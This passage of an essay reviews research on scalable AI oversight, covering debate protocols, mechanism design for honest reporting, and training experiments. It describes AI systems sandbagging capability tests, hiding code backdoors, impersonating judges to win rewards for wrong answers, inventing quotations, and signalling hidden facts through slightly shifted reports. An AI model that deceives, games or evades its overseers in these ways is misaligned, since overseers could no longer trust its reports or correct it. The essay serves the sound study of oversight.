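| Debate | Persuade a judge | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a flaw in a program that still passes its tests | Overseen | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Overseer | 9.4% |

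The success rates are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Suppose that each point of general rating adds one point of skill at the game, and that the first overseer is an even match for a target 400 general points above it. Direct oversight then succeeds half the time. With an intermediate model 200 points above the first overseer, each of the two steps succeeds about 76% of the time, and both succeed about 58% of the time. With three steps, the overall success rate drops to 56% because there are more chances to fail. Engels and colleagues chose the best number of steps for each game.

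Debate's success rate of 51.7%, which *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites as the highest of the four, is hardly better than chance, because a judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates. It can't be compared directly with the 10% for Backdoor Code, because an overseer who plays at random almost never wins the other three games. The 400-point gap is also larger than the range of the data, since the weakest and strongest models on the researchers' list were 274 points apart.

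How ratings change with general ability is more informative than the success rates. Judges' ratings rose with general ability while debaters' ratings stayed flat, which Engels and colleagues found encouraging. The game's design partly explains the flat ratings, since a stronger model argues both sides better. In Backdoor Code, more capable models wrote more working backdoors, but these escaped detection no more often than weaker models' working backdoors.

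Except in debate, these games cannot show whether honesty works better than deception, because the overseen side always tries to deceive and so there are no honest runs to compare. A deceiver that wins 90% of the time would switch to honesty only if honest work did better than that. Engels and colleagues measured one side of this comparison across a wide range of models. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues measured both sides, but across a narrow range.

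### Lies written to order

Both groups produced dishonest behaviour by instructing models to be dishonest, and current models may be poor at it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) told a model to give wrong answers to maths problems. Before training, it sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". A benchmark that uses dishonesty this easy to detect will underestimate *p*(false) and make the protocol look better than it is. After training on a judge's verdicts, the model ignored the instruction and solved the problems, so how a model behaves when told to lie is also a poor guide to how it will behave after training on rewards.

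A more demanding test is to reward the model for deceiving the judge. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* describes an experiment that does this, using the word game Codenames. A small language model learned to give a clue that pointed to as many "good" words as possible and to none of the "bad" ones. One simulated overseer checked only two of the four bad words. The researchers gave the model a bonus that grew with the gap between this overseer's score and a flawless overseer's.

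Without the bonus, the model's clues earned a true score of 2.78 when the negligent overseer worked alone and 2.70 under a form of consultancy in which the model listed the words it was aiming at, so the two arrangements looked about equally safe. With the bonus, the score fell to 1.73 with the overseer alone and 2.35 under consultancy. When a second model pointed out bad words that the overseer had missed, the bonus had almost no effect (2.95 without it and 2.87 with it). The size of the bribe needed to corrupt a model complements the score difference because it shows how much temptation a protocol can withstand. However, this test is harder to run because it requires training, and the evidence so far comes from one artificial game.

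Both tests require known correct answers. An experimenter who doesn't know whether the 400-page proof is correct can't tell which of the two runs is honest. Experimenters can use proofs with known errors instead, if they assume that the judge behaves the same way when nobody knows the answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues accept that a protocol might do well only in fields where the truth is available. Their method could in principle be extended to work that is rated for quality rather than marked true or false, but someone would still have to supply reliable ratings.

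The score difference also takes the participant's methods as fixed. In the example with 0.8 and 0.6, a participant that always chooses the higher-scoring option gains nothing from a slightly better bluff, because lying scores higher than honesty only if the judge believes the bluff with a probability above 0.8. The difference therefore measures how much the participant's deception must improve before it becomes worthwhile, but not how hard that improvement is to find. In the training runs by Kenton and colleagues, a model with no opposing critic began to impersonate the judge in comments inside its solutions, and these comments were associated with high rewards for wrong answers. A benchmark that measured only the model's original ways of lying would have missed this method.

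## What mechanism design can prove about honest behaviour

If its assumptions hold, a mathematical proof can cover every strategy open to the participants, including ones no model has used yet, whereas an experiment can only measure the lies somebody thought to try. Since 2025, economists and computer scientists have proved several results about when participants in AI oversight benefit from being honest. Whether each result applies to a case like the 400-page proof depends on its assumptions.

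### Abilities that a model can hide but not fake

Bergemann and colleagues consider a designer who knows neither an AI agent's goals nor what it can do. They combine these unknowns in the agent's "type", which consists of the actions it can take, its preferences, its beliefs, and the quality of the information it will receive before acting. The agent reports a type, the designer recommends a plan, and the agent then learns something about the situation and acts. The agent's reward can depend on its report, its action, and whatever the designer can observe about the situation. The designer can prohibit an action by setting its reward to minus infinity.

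A report can be a statement, a score on a capability test, a request for permission or a record of behaviour during a trial period. A model that deliberately fails a test is therefore misreporting its type. A model can also misreport without understanding what it is doing. If developers retrain the models they catch misbehaving and keep the rest, selection alone favours models that misbehave only when nobody is watching.

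Some misreports are impossible because weak models can't imitate strong ones. For example, a model that can't find broken lemmas will fail any test that requires finding them. Strong models can still imitate weak ones, so a model that can find broken lemmas can pretend that it can't.

Whether this helps the designer depends on which models have the worse aims. Suppose a model decides how much computing time to spend on a task. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and a model with bias *b* wants to spend *b* more than that. The designer can only cap the spending, and the best cap for a model with bias *b* is 1 − *b*. Now suppose there are two equally common models:

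- The weak model can use at most 0.8 and has a bias of 0.1. The strong one can use 1 and has a bias of 0.4. The designer would like to cap the strong model at 0.6 and leave the weak one alone. But then the strong model would fail the capability test on purpose to escape its cap. The designer can do no better than a single cap of about 0.71, and the test is useless.
- If the biases are the other way round, the designer wants caps of 0.6 for the weak model and 0.9 for the strong one. The strong model has no reason to fail the test and the weak one can't pass it, so the designer does as well as if it knew both types.

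### The revelation principle

A designer could combine tests, interviews and permissions in endless ways, but the revelation principle, a standard result in mechanism design, narrows the search. In the version that Bergemann and colleagues prove, any outcome that some arrangement can produce in equilibrium can also be produced by a mechanism in which the agent is asked to report its type and does best by behaving honestly and obediently.

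The proof starts with any arrangement and one of its equilibria. Under a new mechanism, the agent reports its type, and the mechanism works out what an agent of that type would have done in the old equilibrium and recommends it. If an agent could gain by lying to the new mechanism, it could have gained under the old arrangement by acting like the type it now claims to be, so the old behaviour would not have been an equilibrium.

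The principle doesn't guarantee that the best honest mechanism performs well. In the first case above, the best one ignores the report. The principle does guarantee that honesty is an equilibrium, but there may be others. With several agents, some of these may involve collusion, a problem that Bergemann and colleagues leave for later work.

The designer also has to deter lying and disobedience in combination. Suppose an auditing model gets access to the company's network by falsely claiming that it can't write attack code. If it then only audits, it gains nothing from the lie. If it had told the truth, it would have had no access to abuse. It gains only by lying and then abusing the access, so a developer who tested honesty and obedience separately would miss the problem.

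### Charging a participant for its bias

Suppose a participant tells the judge how confident to be in the 400-page proof. The right figure is θ, the participant reports *a*, and its payoff is −(*a* − θ − *b*)². It does best by reporting θ + *b*. Now the designer charges it 2*b* per unit of confidence, which makes its payoff

−(*a* − θ − *b*)² − 2*ba*.

The slope of this payoff is −2(*a* − θ), which is zero at *a* = θ, so the participant reports the right figure. If θ = 0.6 and *b* = 0.2, the participant would report 0.8 without the charge and 0.6 with a charge of 0.4 per unit.

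The designer needed to know the participant's bias to set this charge, but nothing about the proof. If the designer estimates the bias as *b̂*, the participant reports θ + *b* − *b̂*, which leaves a loss of (*b* − *b̂*)². An estimate of 0.15 cuts the loss from 0.04 without a charge to 0.0025, but an estimate of 0.5 raises it to 0.09. For a population of models with different biases, the best single estimate is the average bias, and the average remaining loss is the variance of the biases.

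Some participants cannot be made honest by any such charge. Suppose the designer wants the report *a*₁ when the right figure is θ₁ and *a*₂ when it is θ₂. For the participant above, a reward based only on the report can achieve this if (*a*₁ − *a*₂)(θ₁ − θ₂) is not negative, meaning that a better proof must not get a lower report. This is a simple case of a general condition derived by Bergemann and colleagues. The inequality is reversed for a saboteur that prefers high reports for bad proofs, with payoff −(*a* − (1 − θ))². No reward based only on the report, however large, can make this saboteur honest. The designer would have to observe something about the proof itself.

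### A weak monitor over a strong participant

If the designer doesn't know the participant's bias *b*, a weaker AI system might be able to detect it, perhaps by reading the participant's reasoning. Bergemann and colleagues study such a monitor, which observes *b* but can't assess the proof. The monitor has its own bias *w*, and the designer has to decide how much power to give the monitor.

The table applies their formulas to a monitor with a bias of 0.1, when θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The losses are the designer's average squared errors.

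| Monitor's power | What it can do | Loss if participant's bias is 0 | Loss if participant's bias is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Accept the report or replace it with 0.5 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Delegation | Limit the range of permitted reports | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Rewards | Set the charge | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor that sets rewards uses a charge of 2(*b* − *w*), so the participant always reports θ + *w*. This replaces the participant's bias with the monitor's. A monitor with permissions accepts both participants' reports. The designer would rather it rejected the biased report, since the default of 0.5 gives a loss of only 0.083, but the monitor partly shares the bias, so the report gives it a smaller loss than it gives the designer.

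Giving the monitor more power can therefore help or hurt. With these numbers, permissions are best if fewer than about 9% of participants have the bias, delegation is best between about 9% and 12%, and rewards are best above about 12%.

Bergemann and colleagues then show that the designer can eliminate the loss by offering the monitor a restricted menu of reward schedules. The monitor picks the schedule that matches the bias it says it has observed. Each schedule contains the usual charge for reports between 0 and 1, and also allows two extreme actions, one far above this range and one far below. The rewards are set so that the participant takes these actions only if the monitor has misstated the bias.

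Suppose the participant's bias is 0.3 and the monitor would like it to report θ + 0.1. If the monitor understates the bias as 0.2, the participant prefers the upper extreme action, say 1.8, whenever θ is above 0.9. The monitor's average loss is then 0.056, compared with 0.010 if it tells the truth. The designer only needs to know an upper limit on the size of the monitor's bias, because a sufficiently extreme action deters every monitor within that limit from lying.

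The result requires squared-error payoffs, a participant that knows θ, and a monitor that observes *b* exactly. The last condition matters a lot because the extreme actions also penalise honest mistakes. If the monitor reads a bias of 0.3 as 0.25, the designer's loss is about 0.036, compared with 0.0225 if the monitor could set any charge. It is also unclear what the extreme action would be in practice. Nobody can report a confidence of 1.8, so the designer would need some other outcome that the monitor dislikes and that the participant would choose in exactly these circumstances.

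When nobody can check participants' work, the designer can still influence their behaviour by comparing their reports. An auditor that has found a flaw will usually think it more likely that a second auditor has found one too. The designer can therefore reward each auditor according to how well the beliefs implied by its report predict the other's report. Bergemann and colleagues prove that such rewards can produce any behaviour the participants are capable of, if every type of participant has different beliefs about the others and rewards can be as large as necessary. However, the designer must know what each type believes. If one type puts 70% on the other auditor finding a flaw and another puts 71%, their proof scales the score to 5,000 times the largest gain from lying.

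### Arguments with an error that nobody can find

The rules of debate already make each debater try to win, so theorists of debate instead ask whether an honest debater can win.

Narrowing a dispute to a step that the judge can check works only if the critic can tell which part of the argument contains the error. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that people debating physics questions often couldn't do this, and called it the obfuscated arguments problem.

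A simple example is a number that is the product of two huge primes. A quick test proves that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors is infeasible. A dishonest debater can claim that the number has no prime factor below some value *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't say which without factoring the number.

Barnes and Christiano also describe how a dishonest debater can build a misleading argument in ordinary language. The debater picks a relevant subclaim that would probably be true if its answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the subclaim supports its answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, it is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to defend almost anything. Barnes and Christiano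 could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were using. Banning long, complicated arguments wouldn't help, because the honest arguments were long and complicated too.

A critic with good reason to think a theorem false may not know which of the proof's 10,000 steps is wrong. If it challenges one at random, the dishonest side wins 9,999 times in 10,000. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed one solution in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024), which is to make the debaters write out the entire argument, but that sacrifices much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

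### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, drop the requirement that the critic find the error. Their critic, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. A debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability for the main claim.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
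3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, which together imply a new probability for the claim.
4. The prover gains if the new probability differs from the old one in the direction it predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. The prover picks a subclaim, and the process repeats. In the last round, the judge's verdict takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

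Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides an error in the same way again, the next estimate is off by about 0.01. The prover therefore gains very little by confusing the estimator.

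Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover, however it lies, some estimator can keep the prover's average reward roughly proportional to how often its answers are right. The computation this estimator needs, relative to the prover's, grows steeply with the number of subclaims in each claim. One factor in their bound is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only when each claim splits into a few subclaims.

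An honest prover also needs protection from a dishonest estimator. Given a correct proof of 100 steps, an estimator can claim that exactly one step is wrong and that each step is equally likely to be the wrong one. It then rejects the proof while giving each step a 99% chance of being right, so the prover can't show that any single estimate is off by more than one percentage point.

The theorem excludes such cases by assuming stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong. When ρ is low, a small chance of error in each subclaim leads to only a small chance of error in the conclusion.

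| Argument | ρ |
|---|---|
| Most studies support the claim, and two-thirds of a large number do | 4 |
| Most studies support the claim, and 50 out of 99 do | 50 |
| A proof with 100 steps, all of them necessary | 100 |

The 400-page proof is thus the worst kind of argument for this protocol to handle. If the designer sets a low ρ, an honest prover may lose with a correct proof. If ρ is high enough to admit the proof, the reward for honesty becomes so small that the protocol is no better than checking steps at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using proof-checking software for mathematics and keeping debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. In a discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes wrote that the protocol doesn't solve the examples she and Christiano had originally given.

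The guarantee holds in a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the other player observes it and responds. In every such equilibrium, if the prover knows the answers to its own subclaims and can find stable arguments, it answers all but a small share of questions correctly. But the share is an average over questions, so the remaining errors could all fall on the questions that matter most.

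The proof also gives no usable way to build the estimator, because it constructs one by repeated adjustment and each adjustment requires the right answers. It shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but not that training would find it. In a reply to a commenter on the summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Irving adds that the estimator must have all the prover's knowledge, which it may lack if the prover is a stronger model.

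### A guarantee for each question

Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found an error in the original theorem and repaired it by changing the definition of stability. They joined as co-authors for the July 2026 revision. With Brown-Cohen, they then wrote *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, whose protocol covers the same class of arguments with a simpler method and a stronger guarantee.

In Li and colleagues' protocol, the defender splits its claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. The critic calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in these answers. If the conclusion is too sensitive, the defender loses at once. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities it calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim. After a fixed number of levels, the judge checks one small claim.

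Suppose the main claim is that most of 99 papers support a statistical assumption, and the defender says that 66 do. If the main claim is false, the defender must have misdescribed at least 17 of the 66. A critic who doesn't know which ones can pick a paper from the 66 at random and have about a one in four chance of finding a false description. If the defender says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single mistake would reverse the conclusion, so the critic objects and wins.

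Honesty is a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other side does. An honest defender with a sufficiently robust argument always wins. A critic who follows the prescribed strategy has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, on every question and against every defender. Li and colleagues expect a dominant-strategy equilibrium to be much easier to reach in training than a Stackelberg equilibrium, because neither side has to adapt to the other.

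However, the known chance of exposing a false claim can be small, such as 1 in 64 with ρ = 4 and three levels of subclaims. The designer would then need 293 debates to expose a false claim with 99% probability, which is still far fewer than the 970,299 small claims at the bottom of an argument that splits into 99 parts at each of three levels. But if training rewards a single debate with 1 point for a win, honesty might earn the defender only 0.016 points more than lying. If lying saved effort worth even 0.02 points, the defender would do better by lying, unless the designer repeated the debate many times before assigning the reward.

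Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better in their setting. If the best argument has sensitivity ρ at each of *d* levels, any checker that is right with probability 1 − ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^*d* human judgments. For a proof in which every step is necessary, ρ^*d* is the number of steps. The result assumes the checker can learn about a human judgment only by asking for it.

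Both debate theorems define the right answer as the one the judge's own small judgments would together imply. If the judge always accepts a subtle misuse of one lemma, a proof that misuses it that way counts as correct, and the theorems guarantee that debaters will defend the proof successfully.

### Honest participants with other aims

A participant usually has some choice about how to reach a correct verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debater that has to establish that a bridge is unsafe. It can do so truthfully while choosing evidence that suggests neglected maintenance, which it wasn't asked to address. Similarly, an auditor that finds six real errors in the 400-page proof, and has to report only one, can pick the one that most damages a particular author.

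Holland and colleagues analyse this freedom in the doubly-efficient protocol, where the prover reports a probability for each step of a long computation and the critic can challenge inaccurate reports. Because honest estimates vary slightly, the critic has to tolerate small differences. The prover can therefore shift every report slightly up or down to signal a hidden yes-or-no fact, with almost no effect on its chance of winning.

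The information revealed grows with the number of steps and with the square of the shift. Even in the case most favourable to the prover, the paper's bounds guarantee that it runs almost no risk only if the shift is below about 1/2,400. Signalling one fact reliably with shifts that small would take on the order of six million steps, so this channel seems narrow. The prover could probably convey much more through its choice of evidence in ordinary language, but the theorems don't measure that.

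As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the critic challenge the average error over a window of recent steps. A window of 256 steps can expose a steady shift of 1/2,400. The honest prover still wins at least 60% of the time, while a prover that steadily shifts its reports wins less than 1% of the time. However, the judge has more to check, and a prover that alternated its shifts in a prearranged pattern would leave the average unchanged.

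### Methods that are not on the list

All these results take the participants' methods as given. Bergemann and colleagues allow for a designer who doesn't know which actions an agent can take, but the designer must still list every possible action and decide how to reward each one. In the training runs by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, the model that learned to impersonate the judge had found an action nobody had listed. A designer could list every possible text, but would still not know which one contained a better way to check a lemma.

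The debate theorems are more flexible because they hold for whatever methods the debaters share, but they give the critic little reason to look for new methods. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, an honest defender with a robust argument wins whatever the critic does, so a critic facing such a defender gains nothing from finding errors faster. The defender gains from a new method only on questions for which it previously had no robust argument. The lower bound on human judgments has the same limitation. A critic that had learned which kinds of lemma tend to fail could get by with fewer judgments, but the model includes no way to learn this and no reward for doing so.

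Economists have studied contracts for agents with unknown options, and Bergemann and colleagues cite Hurwicz and Shapiro (1978) and Carroll's *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (2015) as precedents. A small example shows Carroll's main idea. Suppose an employer knows that a worker can produce output worth 100 at a personal cost of 25, and pays the worker half of the output. The worker can net 50 − 25 = 25, and will choose another option only if it nets at least as much, which requires an output of at least 50. The employer keeps half of the output, and so gets at least 25 whatever other options the worker has.

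A contract like this also lets a worker with a better method profit from using it. But it pays a share of an output that both sides can measure, and the judge of a 400-page proof has no such measure of its correctness. The model also assumes that the worker's unknown options exist from the start, so it can't show whether anyone would spend effort on creating a new one.

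## Whether trained models reach the honest equilibrium

Mechanism design can show that an honest participant has no reason to start lying. But training starts from a model with whatever habits it already has, and changes it in small steps towards responses that have just earned more reward. These steps may lead to the honest equilibrium, a different equilibrium, or no stable behaviour.

### How learning can miss an equilibrium

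In the solver-and-auditor example, the solver bluffs on a share *b* of proofs and the auditor inspects a share *q*. The equilibrium is at *b* = 20% and *q* = 25%. A bluff earns the solver 1 − 4*q* more than honest work, and an inspection earns the auditor 5*b* − 1. Suppose each training step changes both rates in proportion to these gains, with step size η:

*b* → *b* + η(1 − 4*q*) and *q* → *q* + η(5*b* − 1).

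If the solver starts out bluffing on 30% of proofs and the auditor starts out inspecting 25%, bluffs are common enough that the auditor inspects more. The solver then bluffs less, the auditor inspects less in response, and bluffing rises again. With very small training steps, the two rates circle the equilibrium indefinitely. Bluffing swings between 10% and 30%, and undetected bluffs make up 7% to 23% of all proofs, depending on when the designer stops training.

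Larger steps make the rates spiral outwards. Each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium, measured by 5(*b* − 1/5)²/2 + 2(*q* − 1/4)², by 1 + 20η². Smaller steps reduce this growth, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep their debate training stable. A penalty for departing from the model's starting behaviour also damps the cycle, but it pulls the participants back towards that behaviour.

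Learning can also collapse. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' runs with fixed rewards, the auditor stopped objecting once correct solutions became common. At a checkpoint midway through training, it declined to challenge 99.7% of the time. Their training method compares eight responses to the same prompt and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average, so the auditor can learn to challenge only from groups that contain a challenge. At a 0.3% challenge rate, only about 2% of groups would. In the simple model above, by contrast, the auditor would start inspecting again as soon as bluffs became common enough.

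A protocol may also have several equilibria. Suppose the designer trains the judge alongside the debaters. If the judge ignores the arguments and always says 50%, the debaters gain nothing by writing informative ones. If the arguments are uninformative, the judge can't do better than saying 50%. Neither side gains by changing alone, so this is a useless equilibrium. The prover-estimator theorem covers only equilibria in which the prover commits first, and two models that learn together won't necessarily end up in one.

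In Li and colleagues' protocol, neither side has to keep adjusting to the other, but the reward for honesty can be too small for a model to learn from during training.

### When a noisy judge only slows learning

A judge's mistakes make the reward noisy. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) ask when such noise only slows learning and when it reverses the outcome. They define *J* as the share of right answers that a checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. As long as *J* is positive, noise mainly affects how long learning takes. A judge that accepts 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones has a *J* of 0.2, so right answers still earn more on average.

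This is reassuring only if *J* stays positive as the participant learns. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that the errors of AI judges are neither uniform nor independent, since they depend on factors such as the order of the answers and the wording of the prompt. A participant can therefore learn to cause these errors. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers, 30% of ordinary wrong answers, and 95% of wrong answers that use a certain trick. If 1% of wrong answers use the trick, *J* is about 0.59. If all of them do, *J* is −0.05 and training favours wrong answers.

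Kenton, Janzer and colleagues saw something like this when they trained a model against a weaker AI judge without a critic. The model was impersonating the judge in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

### Prover-estimator debate with small models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models to play prover-estimator debate. They trained a separate copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a one-billion-parameter model, for each role. The questions came from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension test used in the earlier debate experiments.

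Each debate began with a claim that a particular answer was correct. At the end, a stronger AI model stood in for the human judge and checked the final subclaim several times, taking a majority vote.

Guan and Hou ran up to 100 rounds of debates. They trained the estimator after every round to lower its Brier score, and trained the prover every fifth round by reinforcement learning. They rewarded the prover for finding subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and for making arguments that led to correct answers, and penalised it for drifting from its original behaviour.

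Neither model learned much. The estimator's Brier score at first varied a little less than an untrained estimator's, but it did not improve steadily, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the starting model's. Guan and Hou remark that a frozen prover would probably have done about as well. When they also trained models with three and eight billion parameters, the estimator's scores still fluctuated heavily and the prover's reward stayed near zero. The largest model took four days to complete 120 rounds.

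In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, even though it could read the passage.

Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in prover-estimator debate don't produce equilibria that models can learn. They describe the failure as structural and say that the agents converged on degenerate strategies, either exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or settling into uninformative play. The measurements fit this description poorly. A prover exploiting the estimator should have earned positive rewards, but this one didn't, and it changed too little to say that it converged on any strategy.

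The estimator's failure isn't evidence of bad incentives either. Guan and Hou trained it by ordinary supervised learning on labels for the subclaims, and it still didn't become well calibrated. The labels may have been too noisy, the subclaims too incoherent, or the model too weak. The prover had at most 20 rounds of training in the main experiment, which may have been too few. These explanations would be less plausible if a model trained in the same setup had learned to answer the questions when rewarded directly for right answers. Guan and Hou describe such a baseline but report no final-answer accuracy for any of their systems.

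They also changed the protocol so that the estimator learns calibration from labels on the intermediate subclaims. In the original, the estimator tries to limit the prover's gains, and only the last subclaim goes to the judge. The debates were shallow and included no deliberately hidden errors, so they didn't test the problem the protocol was designed to solve. The experiment does show that the theorem assumes an ability to write sensible subclaims, which small models may lack. It gives little reason to expect a much stronger model to fail in the same way.

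### What trained debaters learned

An earlier experiment on the same reading test got better results with an eight-billion-parameter model. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) first trained Llama 3 on transcripts of earlier debates, then had it debate copies of itself. At each turn the model wrote two speeches. The judge scored how the debate went after each one, and training made the higher-scoring speech more likely. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had trained on human verdicts because the original agreed with a consultant arguing alone 72% of the time.

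This second stage raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although the training did not reward debaters for making the judge accurate. Training also made consultants more persuasive, but their judges became no more accurate.

After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story. The consultants repeated themselves, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches had already appeared in their first. Debaters that did well with the trained judge also did well with an untrained GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. This suggests the consultants had learned the quirks of one judge.

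The debaters' replies to each other seem to have done little to improve judges' accuracy. Judges were right 77% of the time in debates and 75% of the time when they read arguments for both sides from consultants who never saw each other's work.

Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater a side, so the models never learned which answer to give. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of the co-authors said that the experiments had made supervisors more accurate, but that training the models to be more accurate was still to be done.

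In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve competition-style maths problems and, in a separate role, to criticise its own solutions. A weaker model with fixed weights voted eight times on whether each solution was right. The solver's reward was *r*, the share of votes in favour of the solution, and the critic's reward was 1 − *r*.

| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
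|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The gain in peak accuracy is modest and is based on three training runs without a critic and four with one. More importantly, as training continued past the peak, accuracy declined without a critic but held steady with one. A designer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks, so a method that stays near its peak is much safer to use.

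Kenton, Janzer and colleagues looked for cycles by matching solvers and critics from slightly different stages of training. Early in training, later versions beat earlier ones. After about 40% of training, neither side improved consistently, and no clear cycle appeared. The versions they compared were close together in training, so this test could have missed a slow cycle.

Training did not make the critic honest. At first it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by late training it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. This is because the reward was based on votes, which the critic could only lose by conceding. The solver's answers improved, while the critic learned to quibble with correct ones. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to 50 words, the critic began inventing quotations. Letting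 the solver reply improved the weakened judge's verdicts and the solver's accuracy, but made no difference with the stronger judge. Rebuttals may therefore be worth keeping in training when the judge is weak, even though they changed few verdicts in the tests with untrained critics.

The result also depended on limiting the critic to between 50 and 150 words. In early experiments without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues expect players trained by debate to end up manipulating the judge unless designers restrict them. But a limit this short could also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error, and the 400-page proof may well contain errors that take more than 150 words to explain.

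The reward also overrode instructions to give wrong answers. But Kenton, Janzer and colleagues call such instructions a relatively mild test, and they leave it to later work to study misbehaviour that a model has learned in training.

### Changing the penalties during training

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues kept the rewards fixed and restricted the critic, whereas Agarwal and colleagues changed the rewards. In their model, the designer would most like the solver to be honest and the auditor not to inspect it, since inspections take resources. This isn't an equilibrium, because a solver that nobody inspects gains by bluffing. But models change gradually, so a designer who keeps adjusting the rewards might hold them near this state.

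In the experiment, the solver writes a program or declines the task. The auditor then writes a test that it expects the program to fail, or declines to object. The designer gives each outcome a value:

| Outcome | Value to the designer |
|---|---|
| Right program, no objection | 1 |
| Wrong program, auditor catches it | 0.5 |
| Solver declines | 0.1 |
| Right program, auditor objects | −0.3 |
| Wrong program, auditor misses it | −1 |

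These values differ from the rewards used in training, which are only a means of producing valuable outcomes. A controller chooses among eight tables of rewards and penalties, a much smaller search than one over whole mechanisms in simulation. Training then repeats the following steps 80 times:

1. The controller picks a reward table.
2. The solver trains for 75 steps under that table while the auditor stays fixed.
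3. The auditor trains for 75 steps under the same table while the solver stays fixed.
4. Both models work on a separate set of tasks. The experimenters run the programs against known tests and calculate the average value to the designer.
5. The controller updates its estimate of how good that table is, giving less weight to older results because the models have changed since.

The controller picks a table by Thompson sampling. It draws a random score for each table from a bell curve centred on that table's estimated value, then picks the one with the highest score. The curve is wider for tables with little recent evidence, so the controller keeps trying them.

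Both models started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Training with the adaptive method reduced the share of the solver's responses to new tasks that were wrong programs, which Agarwal and colleagues call hallucinations, from 61.9% to 28.6%. The best of the three main alternatives, which kept the rewards fixed or trained the solver alone, finished at 59.8%. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the rate was 56.75% with the adaptive method and 84% for a pair trained with fixed right-or-wrong rewards.

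Most of this improvement came from declining tasks. When Agarwal and colleagues forced the trained solver to attempt everything, it failed 58% of the first set of tasks and 85% of LiveCodeBench, compared with hallucination rates of 62% and 85% for the original model. The solver was therefore only slightly better at programming, if at all, but it had learned to recognise tasks it couldn't do. When forced to answer the LiveCodeBench tasks it had declined, it failed 99% of them. Declining such tasks is a useful kind of honesty, although the solver completed fewer LiveCodeBench tasks overall than the one trained with fixed right-or-wrong rewards.

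By the designer's own values, the adaptive pair also did worse on LiveCodeBench than the original model. One likely reason is that the designer valued a wrong program that the auditor catches at 0.5 and an honest refusal at only 0.1. With these values, attempting even a hopeless task is worth more on average than refusing if the auditor catches more than about 73% of wrong programs.

It is also unclear how much the controller's choices contributed. Its discounting leaves it with at most about ten rounds' worth of evidence for all eight tables, so its choice of table depends heavily on chance. A run that switched tables at random would show whether the controller had learned anything useful or the models simply benefited from variety. Agarwal and colleagues ran each method only once. Still, their solver, which was about the size of the largest model Guan and Hou tried, did learn from a game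 with another model. It trained for 6,000 steps and had reliable tests to learn from.

### When no test can settle the dispute

The main objection to applying the method more widely is that it depends on those tests. They determine the rewards, and the controller uses them to find out which reward table works. No such tests exist for the 400-page proof, so the designer would need a judge or a debate to settle disputes between the solver and the auditor, and the reliability of judges and debates is the original problem.

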